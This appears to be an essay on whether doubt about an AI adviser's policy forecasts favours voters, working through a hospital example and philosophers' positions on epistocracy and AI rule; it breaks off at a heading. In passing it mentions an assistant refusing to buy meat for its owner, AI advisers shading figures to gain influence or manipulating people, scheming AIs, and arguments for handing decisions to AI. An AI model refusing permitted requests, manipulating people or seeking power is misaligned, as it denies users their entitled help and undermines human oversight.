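# Does doubt about AI policy advice favour democracy? The symmetry objection

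## The two options and what the AI's estimate claims

Some people argue that voters should get their way even when an AI system seems to know more than they do about what a policy would achieve, because nobody can be sure that the AI is right. The symmetry objection is that nobody can be sure that the voters' choice is a good one either, so the uncertainty favours neither side. This is a new form of a dispute as old as Plato, over whether people who know more about public affairs should have more power over those affairs.

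Suppose a country has to reorganise its hospitals, and its voters choose plan D. An AI adviser estimates that an alternative, plan A, would prevent 1,000 more deaths a year than D. Whether the country should switch to A depends partly on what that figure means.

### A number nobody can check directly

The adviser's 1,000 is a prediction of the difference between two futures, not of how many people will die under plan A. The difference is the value of the policy the AI recommends minus the value of the democratic choice. If the AI expects 60,000 hospital deaths a year under D and 59,000 under A, the difference is 1,000 lives in A's favour. A positive difference means that A is the better plan, and a negative one means that D is.

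Suppose the country carries out D and its statisticians count 58,000 deaths in the first year. The AI's estimate for D was off by 2,000. Whether its estimate of the difference between A and D was also wrong depends on how many people would have died under A.

| | Deaths under D | Deaths under A | The difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's forecast | 60,000 | 59,000 | +1,000 |
| What is true, first case | 58,000 | 57,000 | +1,000 |
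| What is true, second case | 58,000 | 59,000 | −1,000 |

In the first case, the AI misjudged both plans but got the difference between them exactly right. In the second, it was right about A, but the voters' plan was better. The country's records are the same in both cases because they include the 58,000 but nothing about A.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Holland writes the effect of a treatment t on a unit u as Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u), the result the unit would show under the treatment minus the result it would show under the alternative, c. Only one of the two results ever happens. A ten-year-old who spends the year on a new arithmetic course gets one test score at the end, and the score the child would have got on the standard course does not exist. In the hospital case, the unit is the whole country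 over the years the plan runs.

Holland warns against concluding that causal knowledge is impossible, and describes two ways round the problem, both of which he says rest on assumptions that nobody can test. One is to assume that things stay the same in the relevant respect. Anyone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the light has been flickering by itself. The other way is statistical. If twenty regions drew plan A by lot and twenty drew plan D, comparing the two groups would estimate the average effect of A across regions. It would not give the effect on any single region, and the estimate would apply to the whole country only if, for instance, patients and surgeons had not moved between regions during the trial.

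The AI's figure is therefore a counterfactual estimate, which compares how things would go under two options when people can observe only one of them. Such estimates can be good or bad, and it takes evidence to tell how reliable an AI's are. But no later count of deaths will show whether the figure was right, in the way an election result does for a poll.

Governments often fail to collect even the indirect evidence. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion probation reform that Britain's Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them by results, although reoffending data took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute it to any one company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. Slightly fewer offenders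 reoffended, but those who did committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Gilbert calls the failure predictable, and the payment scheme does look indefensible. But the reoffending figures only show a change over time. Without a pilot, there was no comparison group to indicate what would have happened in the same years under the old system.

### Which plan, and who decides

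People tend to confuse whether the country should now adopt plan A or plan D with who should have the power to decide questions of this kind, this year and afterwards. An answer to the second question is a standing procedure, which is a settled rule about who decides a whole class of questions. Referendums and parliamentary votes are standing procedures, and a law requiring the health ministry to carry out whatever the AI recommended would be one too.

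In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan at Cato Unbound (2006), the philosopher David Estlund argued that people commit the "expert/boss fallacy" when they infer that someone who is right about what the law should be has a right to make it. He said the inference needs a further premise connecting expertise with authority. He doubts that a suitable one is available, since reasonable citizens could reject the credentials of any group put forward as the experts. But in an earlier paper he allowed that if some people know what a society ought to do, that looks like a strong though not conclusive reason to give them the power to see it done.

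The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. The voters might read the AI's analysis, change their minds and vote for A, in which case the AI's plan wins without anyone losing power. Or a citizen might think that D is a mistake that causes 1,000 deaths a year, but that it was the voters' mistake to make.

The questions also call for different evidence. Assessing the hospital plan requires evidence about the size and sign of one difference, whereas assessing a standing procedure requires evidence about how the AI and the voters would compare over many decisions, often on subjects nobody has thought of yet, and how the procedure itself would affect the country. An AI could be right about hospitals but unreliable on schools. Voters who handed over the power to decide might also find it hard to take back, a risk that does not arise if they only take advice once.

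Albania's Constitutional Court has considered a similar distinction. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), 39 opposition lawmakers asked the court to annul presidential decrees linked to the appointment of Diella, an AI system the government presents as a virtual minister. The court refused on fairly technical grounds, finding that the lawmakers lacked standing and that the provisions had no constitutional effect of their own. But it added that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. On that view, officials may take a machine's advice on a particular matter, but they keep the power to decide and the responsibility for the decision.

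### Two kinds of value, and rule by the knowledgeable

How one judges the standing procedure depends on why one values democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of value democracy can have. It has instrumental value to the extent that it leads to good results compared with other ways of making decisions. It has intrinsic value to the extent that the method itself is good, for example because it is a fair way to decide when people disagree.

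The instrumental case for democracy rests partly on historical evidence. Examples in the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include the many more benefits that African Americans secured from the state after regaining the vote in 1965, and the strong correlation between well-functioning democratic institutions and rights such as fair trial and free expression. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in politics also improved citizens' characters, which would be an instrumental benefit too, though a count of hospital deaths would not measure it. So even someone who cares only about results cannot infer "the AI should decide" from "A is the better plan" alone, because the way a decision is made has results of its own.

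The rival to democracy in this debate is epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people with more knowledge or better judgement. In the usual version, the knowledgeable are a subset of the citizens. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens trace such proposals to the claim that excluding incompetent citizens from decisions would improve outcomes, because competent voters are more likely to vote correctly. They object that selecting voters by observed competence will often produce a biased group, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to restrict the franchise.

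### Why capable AI makes the question pressing

Because an AI adviser is not part of the electorate, nobody has to sort citizens into the competent and the rest, and the worry about biased selection disappears, at least in that form. This is why some philosophers think that AI challenges the theory of democracy more than rule by graduates or economists did.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman considers the most extreme case, an AI that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. An instrumentalist, who values democracy only for its results, can point out that existing systems are biased, that outsiders can hack or manipulate them, and that advanced ones might come to manipulate people. Lechterman accepts these as reasons for delay, but argues that if engineers ever solved these problems, a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept a moral obligation to hand political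 decisions to the AI.

Lechterman is also unsure that appealing to democracy's intrinsic value would help. On one popular view, democracy matters because unequal power makes some people the superiors of others. An AI ruler would not live among its subjects or enjoy the privileges of rank, so it is unclear whom it would place above whom. He thinks a more promising argument is that people under such a ruler would be alienated from a social world they had no hand in making, but he concedes that many might accept this in exchange for a large reduction in injustice.

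It is hard to deny that if only results matter, and the AI reliably gets better results even after counting the effects of the handover itself, instrumentalists have no reason to prefer the voters. But it is difficult to show that the AI is reliably better. Someone would have to establish that a long series of differences in results is positive on the whole, when nobody can observe even one of them. A defender of democracy who argues from humility is attacking this claim of reliability.

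Others object to the handover itself. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) treats deference to a supposedly superintelligent adviser as a new form of epistocracy. It argues that legitimate authority depends on a conditional grant of power among rough equals, who can refuse to renew it. Once people regard an adviser's judgement as superintelligent, hardly anyone will seem qualified to resist it, and the grant becomes unconditional. This is a reason to keep AI advice non-binding, but it doesn't affect whether A would save more lives than D.

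Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, also rejects AI rule, although he argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI more likely to decide correctly than any humans, alone or together. He relies instead on his Collective Moral Achievement Objection, which holds that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from its individual members, adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. If an AI imposes a good hospital plan, the same patients live as if voters had worked out the plan and adopted it themselves, but the achievement is not the country's. A critic will want to know how many deaths a year such a record is worth. However that question is answered, the argument does not depend on doubting the AI, and Donahue intends its lesson to hold however good the technology becomes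 at identifying correct decisions.

In the 2025 surveys behind *How the World Lives with AI*, a report by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 58% of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In a later round, CIP asked 1,103 participants in 69 countries to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, and 65.8% still said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The participants came from an online panel and two thirds of them were under 35, so the percentages are rough. But respondents who accepted the assumption were not refusing because they doubted the AI's accuracy. One widely endorsed explanation was that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. That reason concerns who has a right to rule, and it would still apply if the AI's figures were proven perfect.

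### Two assumptions

To see what doubt about accuracy can do by itself, one has to clear away two other reasons for ignoring the AI.

One reason to doubt an AI's policy advice is that the AI might be lying. This section assumes that it is honest, meaning that it reports its best estimate and how unsure it is, and does not adjust the figure to please the ministry or gain influence. An honest adviser can still be badly wrong. In practice a government would need to check for dishonesty, and finding it would be reason enough to set the advice aside, but it would not show how much weight an honest estimate deserves.

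The second is that people might want different things. If plan A saved lives by closing small local hospitals, a voter who cared a great deal about having one nearby could accept the figure of 1,000 and still vote for D, and better forecasting would not change that voter's mind. So assume that everyone agrees to judge outcomes by deaths prevented, and that the two plans are equal in cost and everything else. This agreement covers only the plans' results. It leaves open whether voting has intrinsic value, so Donahue could accept it without giving up his objection.

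Both assumptions favour the AI's side. Someone who wants to defend plan D by its results can object only that the true difference may be smaller than 1,000, or negative.

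## Identifying the doubt that a humility defence relies on

A citizen who defends plan D by saying "nobody can be sure that the AI is right" has not yet given much of an argument. People who say this can have quite different doubts in mind, and some of those doubts have nothing to do with the AI's forecast. It helps to write the defence out as premises:

1. Nobody can be sure that plan A would do better than plan D, because of some particular doubt.
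2. If nobody can be sure that an alternative would do better, the country should keep to the democratic decision.
3. So the country should keep to plan D.

An argument of this form is a humility defence. The doubt in premise 1 could be of at least four kinds. Perhaps the AI's model of the hospital system is poor because it ignores how long ambulances take to reach the new sites. Perhaps the model is as good as it could be, but nobody can predict how surgeons and patients will respond to a reorganisation. Perhaps there is no correct answer about which plan is better. Or perhaps there is a correct answer and somebody knows it, but the country cannot tell who. Better data might fix a poor model, but it would not help if there were no correct answer.

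The conclusion needs to be identified as carefully as the doubt. Someone who defends plan D might mean that D is better than A, in which case the AI is wrong even about which plan is better. She might mean only that D is no worse. Or she might make no claim about deaths and hold that nobody may override the voters, which could be true even if D is a disaster. Philosophers who appeal to ignorance differ on both the doubt and the conclusion, and most claim less for democracy than one might expect.

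### Doubting the AI's model

Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, argues that algorithms cannot do the really political part of politics, and that no amount of technical progress will change this. An algorithm works on a problem somebody has already defined, and strips away the context to make the problem calculable. It cannot work out which features of an unforeseen situation are relevant, a difficulty that philosophers and computer scientists call the frame problem. But political problems are usually undefined at first. People argue, for example, about whether a country's hospital problem is its death rate, its rural access or its nurses' pay.

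Parts of this argument are out of date. Innerarity describes artificial intelligence in terms of "if… then" decision trees and binary categories, and contrasts a child who recognises cats after seeing two pictures with a machine that needs an enormous number. This is a fair description of some older software, but the language models that people now consult take messy questions in ordinary words, along with any context the user supplies, and can suggest several ways of defining the problem. A defence of democracy that depends on machines being inherently unable to do something could fail because a later machine does it.

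Another of Innerarity's arguments depends much less on how machines work. He thinks a decision is political when it is still unclear what to do after people have gathered the facts, consulted the experts and run the calculations. "Democracy exists because of not knowing," he writes. This doubt is about whether information can settle political questions at all, so a better AI would not remove it.

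Innerarity gives two defences of the voters' choice. The first is that democracy usually produces better decisions than its alternatives. He supports this with general reasoning about error, treating pluralism, limits on concentrated power and the regular review of agreements as strategies for avoiding it, but he does not compare results. The second is that democracy's ultimate legitimacy comes from popular authorisation, not from the quality of its decisions. His doubts about algorithms can support only the first defence, since popular authorisation would matter just as much if algorithms were perfect.

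Even the claim about quality does not obviously apply to the hospital case. Innerarity grants that algorithms are a great help with problems that require a lot of data or precise measurement of impacts. The hospital case is roughly that kind of problem, because the AI is comparing two fixed plans and the voters agree to judge them by deaths prevented.

### Doubting that anyone can predict a society

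The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman raises a doubt that applies directly to the hospital forecast. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he says that to choose policies well, people would need to know which problems are real, which are serious enough to deserve public money, what causes them, which policies would help without doing more harm than good, and which politicians could get those policies through. He thinks it may be impossible to know which policies would do more good than harm.

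Friedman gives his reasons in *Power Without Knowledge*, which Gunn (2020) explains chapter by chapter in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*. Most policies work by changing what people do, which depends on how they interpret their situation. Their interpretations depend on ideas they have picked up over a lifetime. These ideas differ from person to person, including between the people who make a policy and the people who live under it. Friedman adds that this variation is not random noise that probability theory could handle, because each person's ideas have their own particular causes. So policymakers will often misjudge how people will react, and their policies will have consequences that nobody intended.

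Suppose plan A pays surgeons a bonus for low death rates. Some surgeons might see this as a reward for skill and train harder, while others might see it as a reason to turn away the sickest patients. The AI's figure of 1,000 depends on how many would do each. More computing power would not necessarily improve the prediction, because the difficulty lies in how surgeons would respond to the bonus.

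Friedman's doubt about prediction is a matter of degree. He accepts that schools and mass media give people many ideas in common, and that research on a particular population can overturn the presumption that its members think differently. An AI that had read what thousands of surgeons wrote about earlier bonus schemes might predict their response to a new one better than most ministries could. His doubt is stronger for a plan that relies on bonuses than for one that mainly buys new equipment.

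Gunn stresses that Friedman does not offer this as a defence of democracy either. People who vote to solve social problems need the same knowledge as experts, and Friedman calls them "citizen-technocrats". He thinks that experts are prone to dogmatism, because someone with a well-developed theory tends to notice whatever fits it. Ordinary voters are more open-minded, but they often don't suspect that a well-meant policy could backfire. He calls the choice between the two groups a Hobson's choice, and says that nobody can know whether either group's mistakes will outweigh the problems it solves.

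Friedman prefers a system he calls exitocracy, which leaves as many decisions as possible to individuals who can walk away from a bad job or service, and redistributes wealth so that they can afford to. He argues that people are better at telling when their own shoes pinch than at choosing shoes for millions of strangers. For hospitals, this might mean letting patients choose where to go instead of adopting a national plan from either the AI or the voters. Someone who uses Friedman's doubt to defend plan D therefore gets no support from the rest of his theory.

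Gunn is more willing to use the doubt against rule by experts. In *Against Epistocracy* (2019) he argues that there is no reason to think experts know enough to avoid errors as damaging as those of voters, citing the link between political knowledge and dogmatism and how often social scientists disagree. At most, this shows that democracy is no worse than rule by experts. Strictly, it shows only that nobody has established that experts are better, a point Gibbons presses in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*. Gunn also thinks there are important reasons for democracy that do not depend on its results, so his case does not rest on ignorance alone. His evidence about dogmatism concerns politically knowledgeable people, and researchers would have to test whether a given AI has the same fault.

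In *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, Reiss (2019) makes the bolder claims that there is no such thing as superior political judgement and that there is no uncontroversial knowledge in social science. Yet he concludes only that experts need to be kept in check and not given more power. A government could accept all of this and still adopt plan A, as long as the AI remained an adviser.

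### Doubting that we can tell who knows best

Friedman concedes in a note to his essay that an individual social scientist may well have reached an adequate conclusion about some issue. But outsiders can't tell which one has. This doubt is separate from the one about predictability, since it is compatible with someone having the right answer.

Gibbons separates the problem of identifying knowledgeable voters from the question of whether they would decide competently once identified. *Finding the Epistocrats* addresses the identification problem. It gives an account of political competence, argues that a supporter of epistocracy has no way to identify the people who have it, and concludes that nobody can put epistocracy into practice. If the argument works, it rules out one alternative to democracy, but it does not show that voters in a democracy choose well, or even that they choose no worse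 than the competent few would.

In *The Promise and Peril of Epistocracy*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin (2019) agrees with the philosopher Jason Brennan, a leading advocate of epistocracy, that voters' ignorance and bias make the majority's right to rule questionable. But he objects that we may lack the knowledge needed to make epistocracy work well, which includes knowing how to design and run the institutions as well as how to pick the right people. In a later chapter, which he summarises in *My New Book Chapter on "Top-Down and Bottom-Up Solutions"*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin says that we should be wary of such schemes on a large scale but should not reject them categorically. He sees more promise in "foot voting", in which people choose the laws they live under by moving. Somin's doubt therefore counts against a large transfer of power to the knowledgeable, but he does not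 think it makes voting at the ballot box a good way to decide.

Using an AI adviser avoids the need to sort the citizens, but someone still has to choose the AI. Suppose a second system, as well regarded as the first, estimates that plan A would cause 400 more deaths a year than plan D. At least one of the two systems is wrong about which plan would cause more deaths, and a country that carries out only one plan may never learn which system it is. This would be a good reason not to give either system the power to decide, but it would give little reason to think the voters were right, because the country can't tell which forecaster is better, and it could still be either system.

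### Doubting that there is a correct answer

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who defended parliamentary democracy while fascism and Soviet communism were on the rise, started from a doubt about values. His *Absolutism and Relativism in Philosophy and Politics* (1948) argues that philosophical absolutism has much in common with autocracy, and relativism with democracy. Absolutists believe in a reality independent of human knowledge, and therefore in the possibility of absolute truths and values, while relativists recognise only relative ones.

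Baume and Ragazzoni (2026), in *Relativism and Leadership in Hans Kelsen's Theory of Democracy*, explain why. Plato believed that there was an absolute good and that very few people could know it. If he was right, it would be irrational to let the many outvote those few. Kelsen thought that Plato's politics followed quite consistently from his philosophy, and he rejected the philosophy. His own argument runs roughly as follows:

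1. Nobody can establish by reason which ultimate values are the right ones.
2. Only someone who knew this could claim a right to rule over everybody else.
3. So nobody has such a right, and people should count as equals in politics.

Getting from equality to majority rule requires a further premise, which is about freedom rather than doubt. Kelsen held that under majority rule the people who approve of the laws always outnumber those who live under them unwillingly. He returned to doubt in arguing that the majority must never be able to destroy the minority, because the minority may have been right. He therefore wanted constitutional rights and special majorities for the most important decisions.

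Kelsen was not consistent about how closely relativism and democracy are connected. *Compromised Truth* (Sferrazza Papa, 2023) quotes an early work in which he wrote that the idea of democracy presupposes relativism. By 1955 he claimed only a "congeniality" between them and denied that the connection was logically necessary. He also denied that anyone could objectively determine the common good, and added that ordinary people would be very unlikely to recognise it if there were one. His view therefore supports the conclusion that nobody may override others on the ground of knowing what is good, but he never argued that voters know best.

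Kelsen's view hardly bears on the AI's forecast that plan A would save 1,000 lives. He distinguished judgements of value from judgements of fact, and thought that people could verify the factual ones. The forecast that fewer patients would die under plan A is a factual claim, although, as a counterfactual estimate, it is harder to verify than most. The voters already agree that fewer deaths are better. Kelsen's view would be relevant if plan A saved lives by closing village hospitals and people disagreed about whether that was worth it. Baume (2013), in *Hans Kelsen and the Case for Democracy*, explains that Kelsen saw preferring one value to another as a decision rather than a discovery, and thought that the procedure leading to the decision made it democratic.

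Uncertainty about values also matters in the debate over who should choose the rules that AI systems follow. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its owner. If we were certain that buying meat was wrong, we could justify the restriction by showing that it was correct. But reasonable people disagree about meat, about whether such questions have a single correct answer, and about how anyone would find it. So this theoretical justification is not available. Steingrüber and Baum say this leaves a "justificatory gap", which supporters of democratic approaches hope to fill with a political justification, namely that the rule is legitimate because the people affected by it had a say.

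The two authors are careful about how little the uncertainty shows by itself. It makes it possible that a rule is illegitimate, but it does not make the rule illegitimate. Someone who wants to defend the democratic approach on the ground that it prevents illegitimate coercion has four more things to establish:

- The rule really coerces people. An owner who can easily switch to another assistant, or walk to the butcher, is not coerced.
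- The coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process would justify it. Any such process has rules of its own, such as equal votes, and these need a justification too.
- Experts could not justify it in some other way.

The argument also relies on the premise that coercion is wrong unless somebody can justify it, which is in tension with the claim that we are very unsure about right and wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest in reply that we may be more certain about some moral claims than about others.

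Experts could use a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". They would score each option according to each moral theory, multiply each score by their confidence in the theory, and add up the results. Suppose the assistant's designers have 30% confidence in a theory on which blocking the purchase is worth 10 points, and 70% confidence in one on which it is worth −5. Blocking then scores 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5. Allowing the purchase scores 0 on both theories, so the assistant should allow it. The designers have decided without knowing which theory is true and without holding a vote. A supporter of the democratic approach has to explain what is wrong with the rule, or why coercion requires a different kind of justification.

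Steingrüber and Baum end by favouring a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, at least for some uses of AI. They do not conclude that the public's answer would be better, or even no worse. At most, their argument offers a defender of democracy the claim that nobody may impose contested values on others without some justification, and that a democratic process is one possible way to provide it.

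### Mill on acting without certainty

The broadest doubt is that anybody might be wrong about anything. Mill uses it in *On Liberty* (1859) to argue against censorship. He says that the opinion the authorities want to suppress may be true. They will deny this, but they are not infallible, and they have no authority to decide the question for everyone else and deprive them of the means of judging it. He also complains that people readily admit to being fallible in general but rarely take precautions against error, or allow that an opinion they feel very certain of might be one of their mistakes.

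This seems to prove too much. If the possibility of error is a reason not to ban a book, it also seems to be a reason to do nothing at all. Mill has an objector raise this worry. The objector says that governments have levied unjust taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody infers that they should never tax or fight. People can't be absolutely certain, but they can be sure enough for the purposes of life, and they must act on the opinions they have. The objector concludes that a government that bans an opinion it believes to be false and harmful assumes no more than it does whenever it acts.

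Mill replies that suppressing dissent assumes much more than acting on an opinion does. Presuming that an opinion is true because people have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed is different from assuming it is true in order to stop them from trying. He thinks fallible people are entitled to act on their opinions precisely because others are completely free to contradict them.

Mill's answer makes it hard to use his doubt to defend plan D. If the ministry publishes the AI's estimate, invites everyone to attack it, hears nothing that refutes it and adopts plan A, Mill's argument gives no ground for complaint, although the estimate might still be wrong. If the ministry instead keeps to plan D and forbids newspapers to print the estimate, it assumes infallibility on the voters' behalf.

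So fallibility, as Mill uses it, supports the rule that no decision-maker, whether voters, experts or a machine, may put its opinions beyond challenge. That rule does not favour D over A, or even equal votes. Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill proposed giving extra votes to the better educated. One could defend democracy on this basis by arguing that elections are unusually good at keeping decisions open to challenge, much as Karl Popper valued them for letting people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. But that defence would depend on a claim about what elections do, which would need its own evidence.

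### Doubts, targets and conclusions

| Defence | Doubt | Target | Conclusion about democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innerarity | Algorithms cannot handle ambiguous questions, and facts rarely settle political ones | The AI's model, and the idea that calculation could replace politics | It usually decides better; separately, popular authorisation makes its decisions legitimate |
| Friedman | Nobody can reliably predict how people with different ideas will respond to a policy | Forecasts by experts and by voters | None in its favour; individuals should decide more for themselves |
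| Gunn | Experts may know too little and be too dogmatic | The claim that experts would make less damaging mistakes | At most, that it is no worse |
| Somin | We may not know enough to make epistocracy work | Large transfers of power to the knowledgeable | Epistocracy is not a safe replacement for it, but voting remains a poor way to decide |
| Kelsen | Nobody can prove which ultimate values are right | Anyone's claim to rule because they know the good | Nobody may override the others on that ground |
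| Steingrüber and Baum | We do not know which norms are correct, or whether any are | Rules that experts choose for AI systems | Nobody may impose contested values without justification, which it might supply |
| Mill | Anyone may be wrong | Silencing an opinion | None about which plan is better; nobody may close the discussion |

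## Checking whether the doubt counts equally against the democratic choice

Suppose the citizen who defends plan D makes the bolder claim, that the country can expect better results from D because nobody can be sure that the AI is right. The symmetry objection to this runs as follows:

1. "A is better than D" means that the difference is positive, and "D is better than A" means that it is negative.
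2. Someone who can't tell whether the difference is positive can't tell whether it is negative either.
3. So a doubt that leaves the sign of the difference unknown supports neither claim.
4. A humility defence offers nothing in D's favour except a doubt of this kind.
5. So a humility defence gives no reason to expect better results from D than from A.

The argument depends mostly on step 1. Knowing how D will turn out is not enough to tell whether D is better than A, because that also depends on how A will turn out. Suppose everyone knows that 60,000 people a year will die under D, while deaths under A could be anywhere from 50,000 to 70,000. A could then be better or worse than D.

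The objection also challenges the rule behind the humility defence, that the country should keep to D if nobody can be sure that A would do better. If D and A are swapped, the rule becomes that the country should adopt A if nobody can be sure that D would do better. Nobody can be sure of that either, so the same doubt supports both plans. A defender of D can accept the original rule and reject the swapped one only by pointing to something that sets D apart, such as already being in place. That might be a good reason, but it is a different kind of reason from doubt, and she would have to defend it.

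None of this requires 50-50 odds. A minister "can't be sure" of plan A whether she is 50% or 90% confident in it. The humility defence is even weaker at 90%, because she can then admit her doubt and still think A is much the better bet.

The objection has no settled name. Philosophers have used it against particular opponents for decades, usually without labelling it. The closest label is "epistocratic tu quoque", which Gibbons uses for one application of the idea in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* *Tu quoque* is Latin for "you too" and the usual name for the fallacy of dismissing a criticism because the critic is no better. The symmetry objection differs from the fallacy because someone who raises it can accept the doubt about the AI in full and dispute only what follows from it.

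### Losing a reason for A without gaining one for D

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can spoil a piece of evidence. Suppose a wall looks red to a visitor. If a friend who painted it says it is white, the visitor has a rebutting reason, which supports the opposite conclusion. If the visitor learns instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, the visitor has an undercutting reason. The wall's appearance is now only weak evidence that it is red, but the lamp is not evidence that it is white or any other colour.

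Suppose a minister has no idea whether hospital plan A or plan D is better, and gives each a 50% chance. The AI's estimate raises her confidence in A to 90%. Then an auditor discovers that somebody had loaded another country's death records into the system by mistake. This is an undercutting reason, and it returns her confidence in A to 50%. If she had instead learned that more patients died under A than under D in a large trial, she would have had a rebutting reason, and her confidence in A might have fallen to 20%.

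The auditor's discovery raises the minister's confidence in plan D from 10% to 50%, but this only returns it to where it was before the AI gave its estimate, and no further discovery of this kind could push it higher. Her prior is what she believed about the difference before hearing the estimate, including how sure she was. If her prior had favoured D, perhaps because experienced surgeons had advised her to choose it, she would go back to favouring D. The surgeons' advice would then be her reason for choosing D, and a critic could ask how good that advice was.

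Doubt about the AI does count in favour of D when it rests on evidence that the AI errs against D. Suppose researchers have checked the AI's earlier estimates against trials and found that it overstated the benefits of reorganisation by about 1,500 lives each time. An estimate of 1,000 from this system would then suggest that D is better by 500. Such evidence amounts to a rival forecast, so someone who has it does not need to appeal to humility. Saying only that the AI might be wrong does not provide this evidence.

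### Doubt about the world

Other doubts, unrelated to the AI's competence, make the outcomes of both plans harder to predict. Nobody knows how surgeons, patients and ambulance crews will respond to a reorganisation, and D is a reorganisation too.

To see what it does to the choice, take the AI's forecast of 60,000 deaths under D and 59,000 under A, and suppose that the standard deviation of its error, which is roughly the typical size of the error, is the same for each plan. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares. With 500 for each plan it comes to √(500² + 500²), or about 707. If the errors also follow a bell curve, one can work out the chance that A is better:

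| Typical error for each plan | Typical error for the difference | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 707 | 92% |
| 3,000 | 4,243 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 14,142 | 53% |

More doubt brings the chance closer to 50% but never below it, because the curve widens while its centre stays at 1,000 lives in A's favour. The same is true if A is harder to predict than D, because extra uncertainty about A alone also widens the curve without moving its centre.

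Some doubts about the world do not make the comparison between the two plans any less certain. A severe flu winter would add thousands of deaths under either plan, but if it added the same number to both, the difference between them would not change. So a list of everything nobody can predict about hospitals in the next decade may include many things that are irrelevant to the choice.

Doubt about the world, unlike doubt about the AI, can also weaken the voters' own reasons. The auditor's discovery about the death records leaves the surgeons' advice as good as before. But if nobody can predict how people will respond to a reorganisation, the surgeons can't either. This is why Friedman's doubt about prediction is a poor defence of plan D, as he saw himself.

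### Bias among the knowledgeable

The debate about epistocracy has the same gap between weakening the other side's case and making one's own. Gunn and other critics cite research linking political knowledge with dogmatism and partisan bias, and warn that giving knowledgeable people more power might make policy worse.

Gibbons answers that even if the research shows this, it cannot by itself establish that democracies would do better. The critics have described a defect in one group of decision-makers. To show that the other group does better, they would need evidence that psychology experiments do not provide: how much damage ignorant voters do compared with knowledgeable but stubborn ones, how important the issues are on which each group goes wrong, and how far politicians respond to each group.

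A critic could reply that she only wanted to undercut the claim that epistocracy is better, not to show that democracy is. Gibbons accepts that this position is consistent, but it leaves open which system is better. He thinks that people who are willing to experiment with institutions should then regard epistocracy as a serious option.

Gibbons also doubts that the research is as damaging as the critics suppose. In experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, participants counted as knowledgeable if they scored in the top half on a seventeen-question quiz about facts such as the share of Congress needed to override a presidential veto. An Italian study used just three questions. Someone in the top half of such a quiz may have little in common with the economists and political scientists an epistocrat would put on a council. Taber and Lodge also warned against reading their results as praise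 for the uninformed, who in their view show less bias because they lack the motivation and ability to defend their attitudes. These are fair points, but they don't show that the experts are less biased, and Gibbons concedes that evidence for this is missing.

The "tu quoque" applies when a critic of epistocracy shifts from the rationality of individuals to that of groups. If an epistocrat proposes to screen the council's members for bias, the critic can correctly reply that a group of rational people may still make irrational decisions. This follows from what philosophers of science call the Independence Thesis, which says that a group can be rational when its members are not, and vice versa. Scientists who cling dogmatically to their theories, for example, can help a scientific community reach the truth, because good theories then survive long enough for others to test them properly. By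 the same reasoning, a council of biased experts may also do well as a group, which undermines the critic's original complaint that the experts are individually biased.

People often defend elections by saying that the mistakes of millions of ignorant voters cancel out. Anyone who says this has to allow that the mistakes of several flawed AI systems might also cancel out if a government averaged their estimates. Whether mistakes cancel out is a factual question in both cases. Voters who watch the same news may all make the same mistake, and so may AI systems that learned from the same data.

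### Beating the alternative

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, applies a comparative standard to a much larger transfer of power. Bentham's Bulldog argues that humanity should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, as long as those systems reason carefully about ethics and change their values in response. One worry is that the AIs might end up pursuing something that people today would find alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies in part that the future will probably be far from ideal anyway, so for a handoff to be desirable "it must only beat the alternative".

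This standard seems right. It would be unreasonable to reject a handoff because the AIs would make terrible mistakes, without asking how terrible the mistakes would be if people stayed in charge. The symmetry objection is that the hospital case needs the same kind of comparison.

But we can't tell from the standard who meets it. The essay's case that AIs would do better rests partly on Bentham's Bulldog's guesses about the very long run. One is that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of the value of a future that follows a sensible compromise among moral theories. Another is that, if there are moral truths to find, the compromise future would have less than a tenth of the value of the best one. If people can't be trusted to forecast what democracies will do over such a period, it is hard to see why anyone should trust these forecasts either.

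The essay does not claim that present AI systems would win the comparison. Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to have stable preferences, skill at philosophy, and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company, along with strong evidence that they are not scheming. These conditions are there because someone has to show that the AIs would be better, and a low opinion of human government is not enough to show that.

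### Strauss on doubt and tolerance

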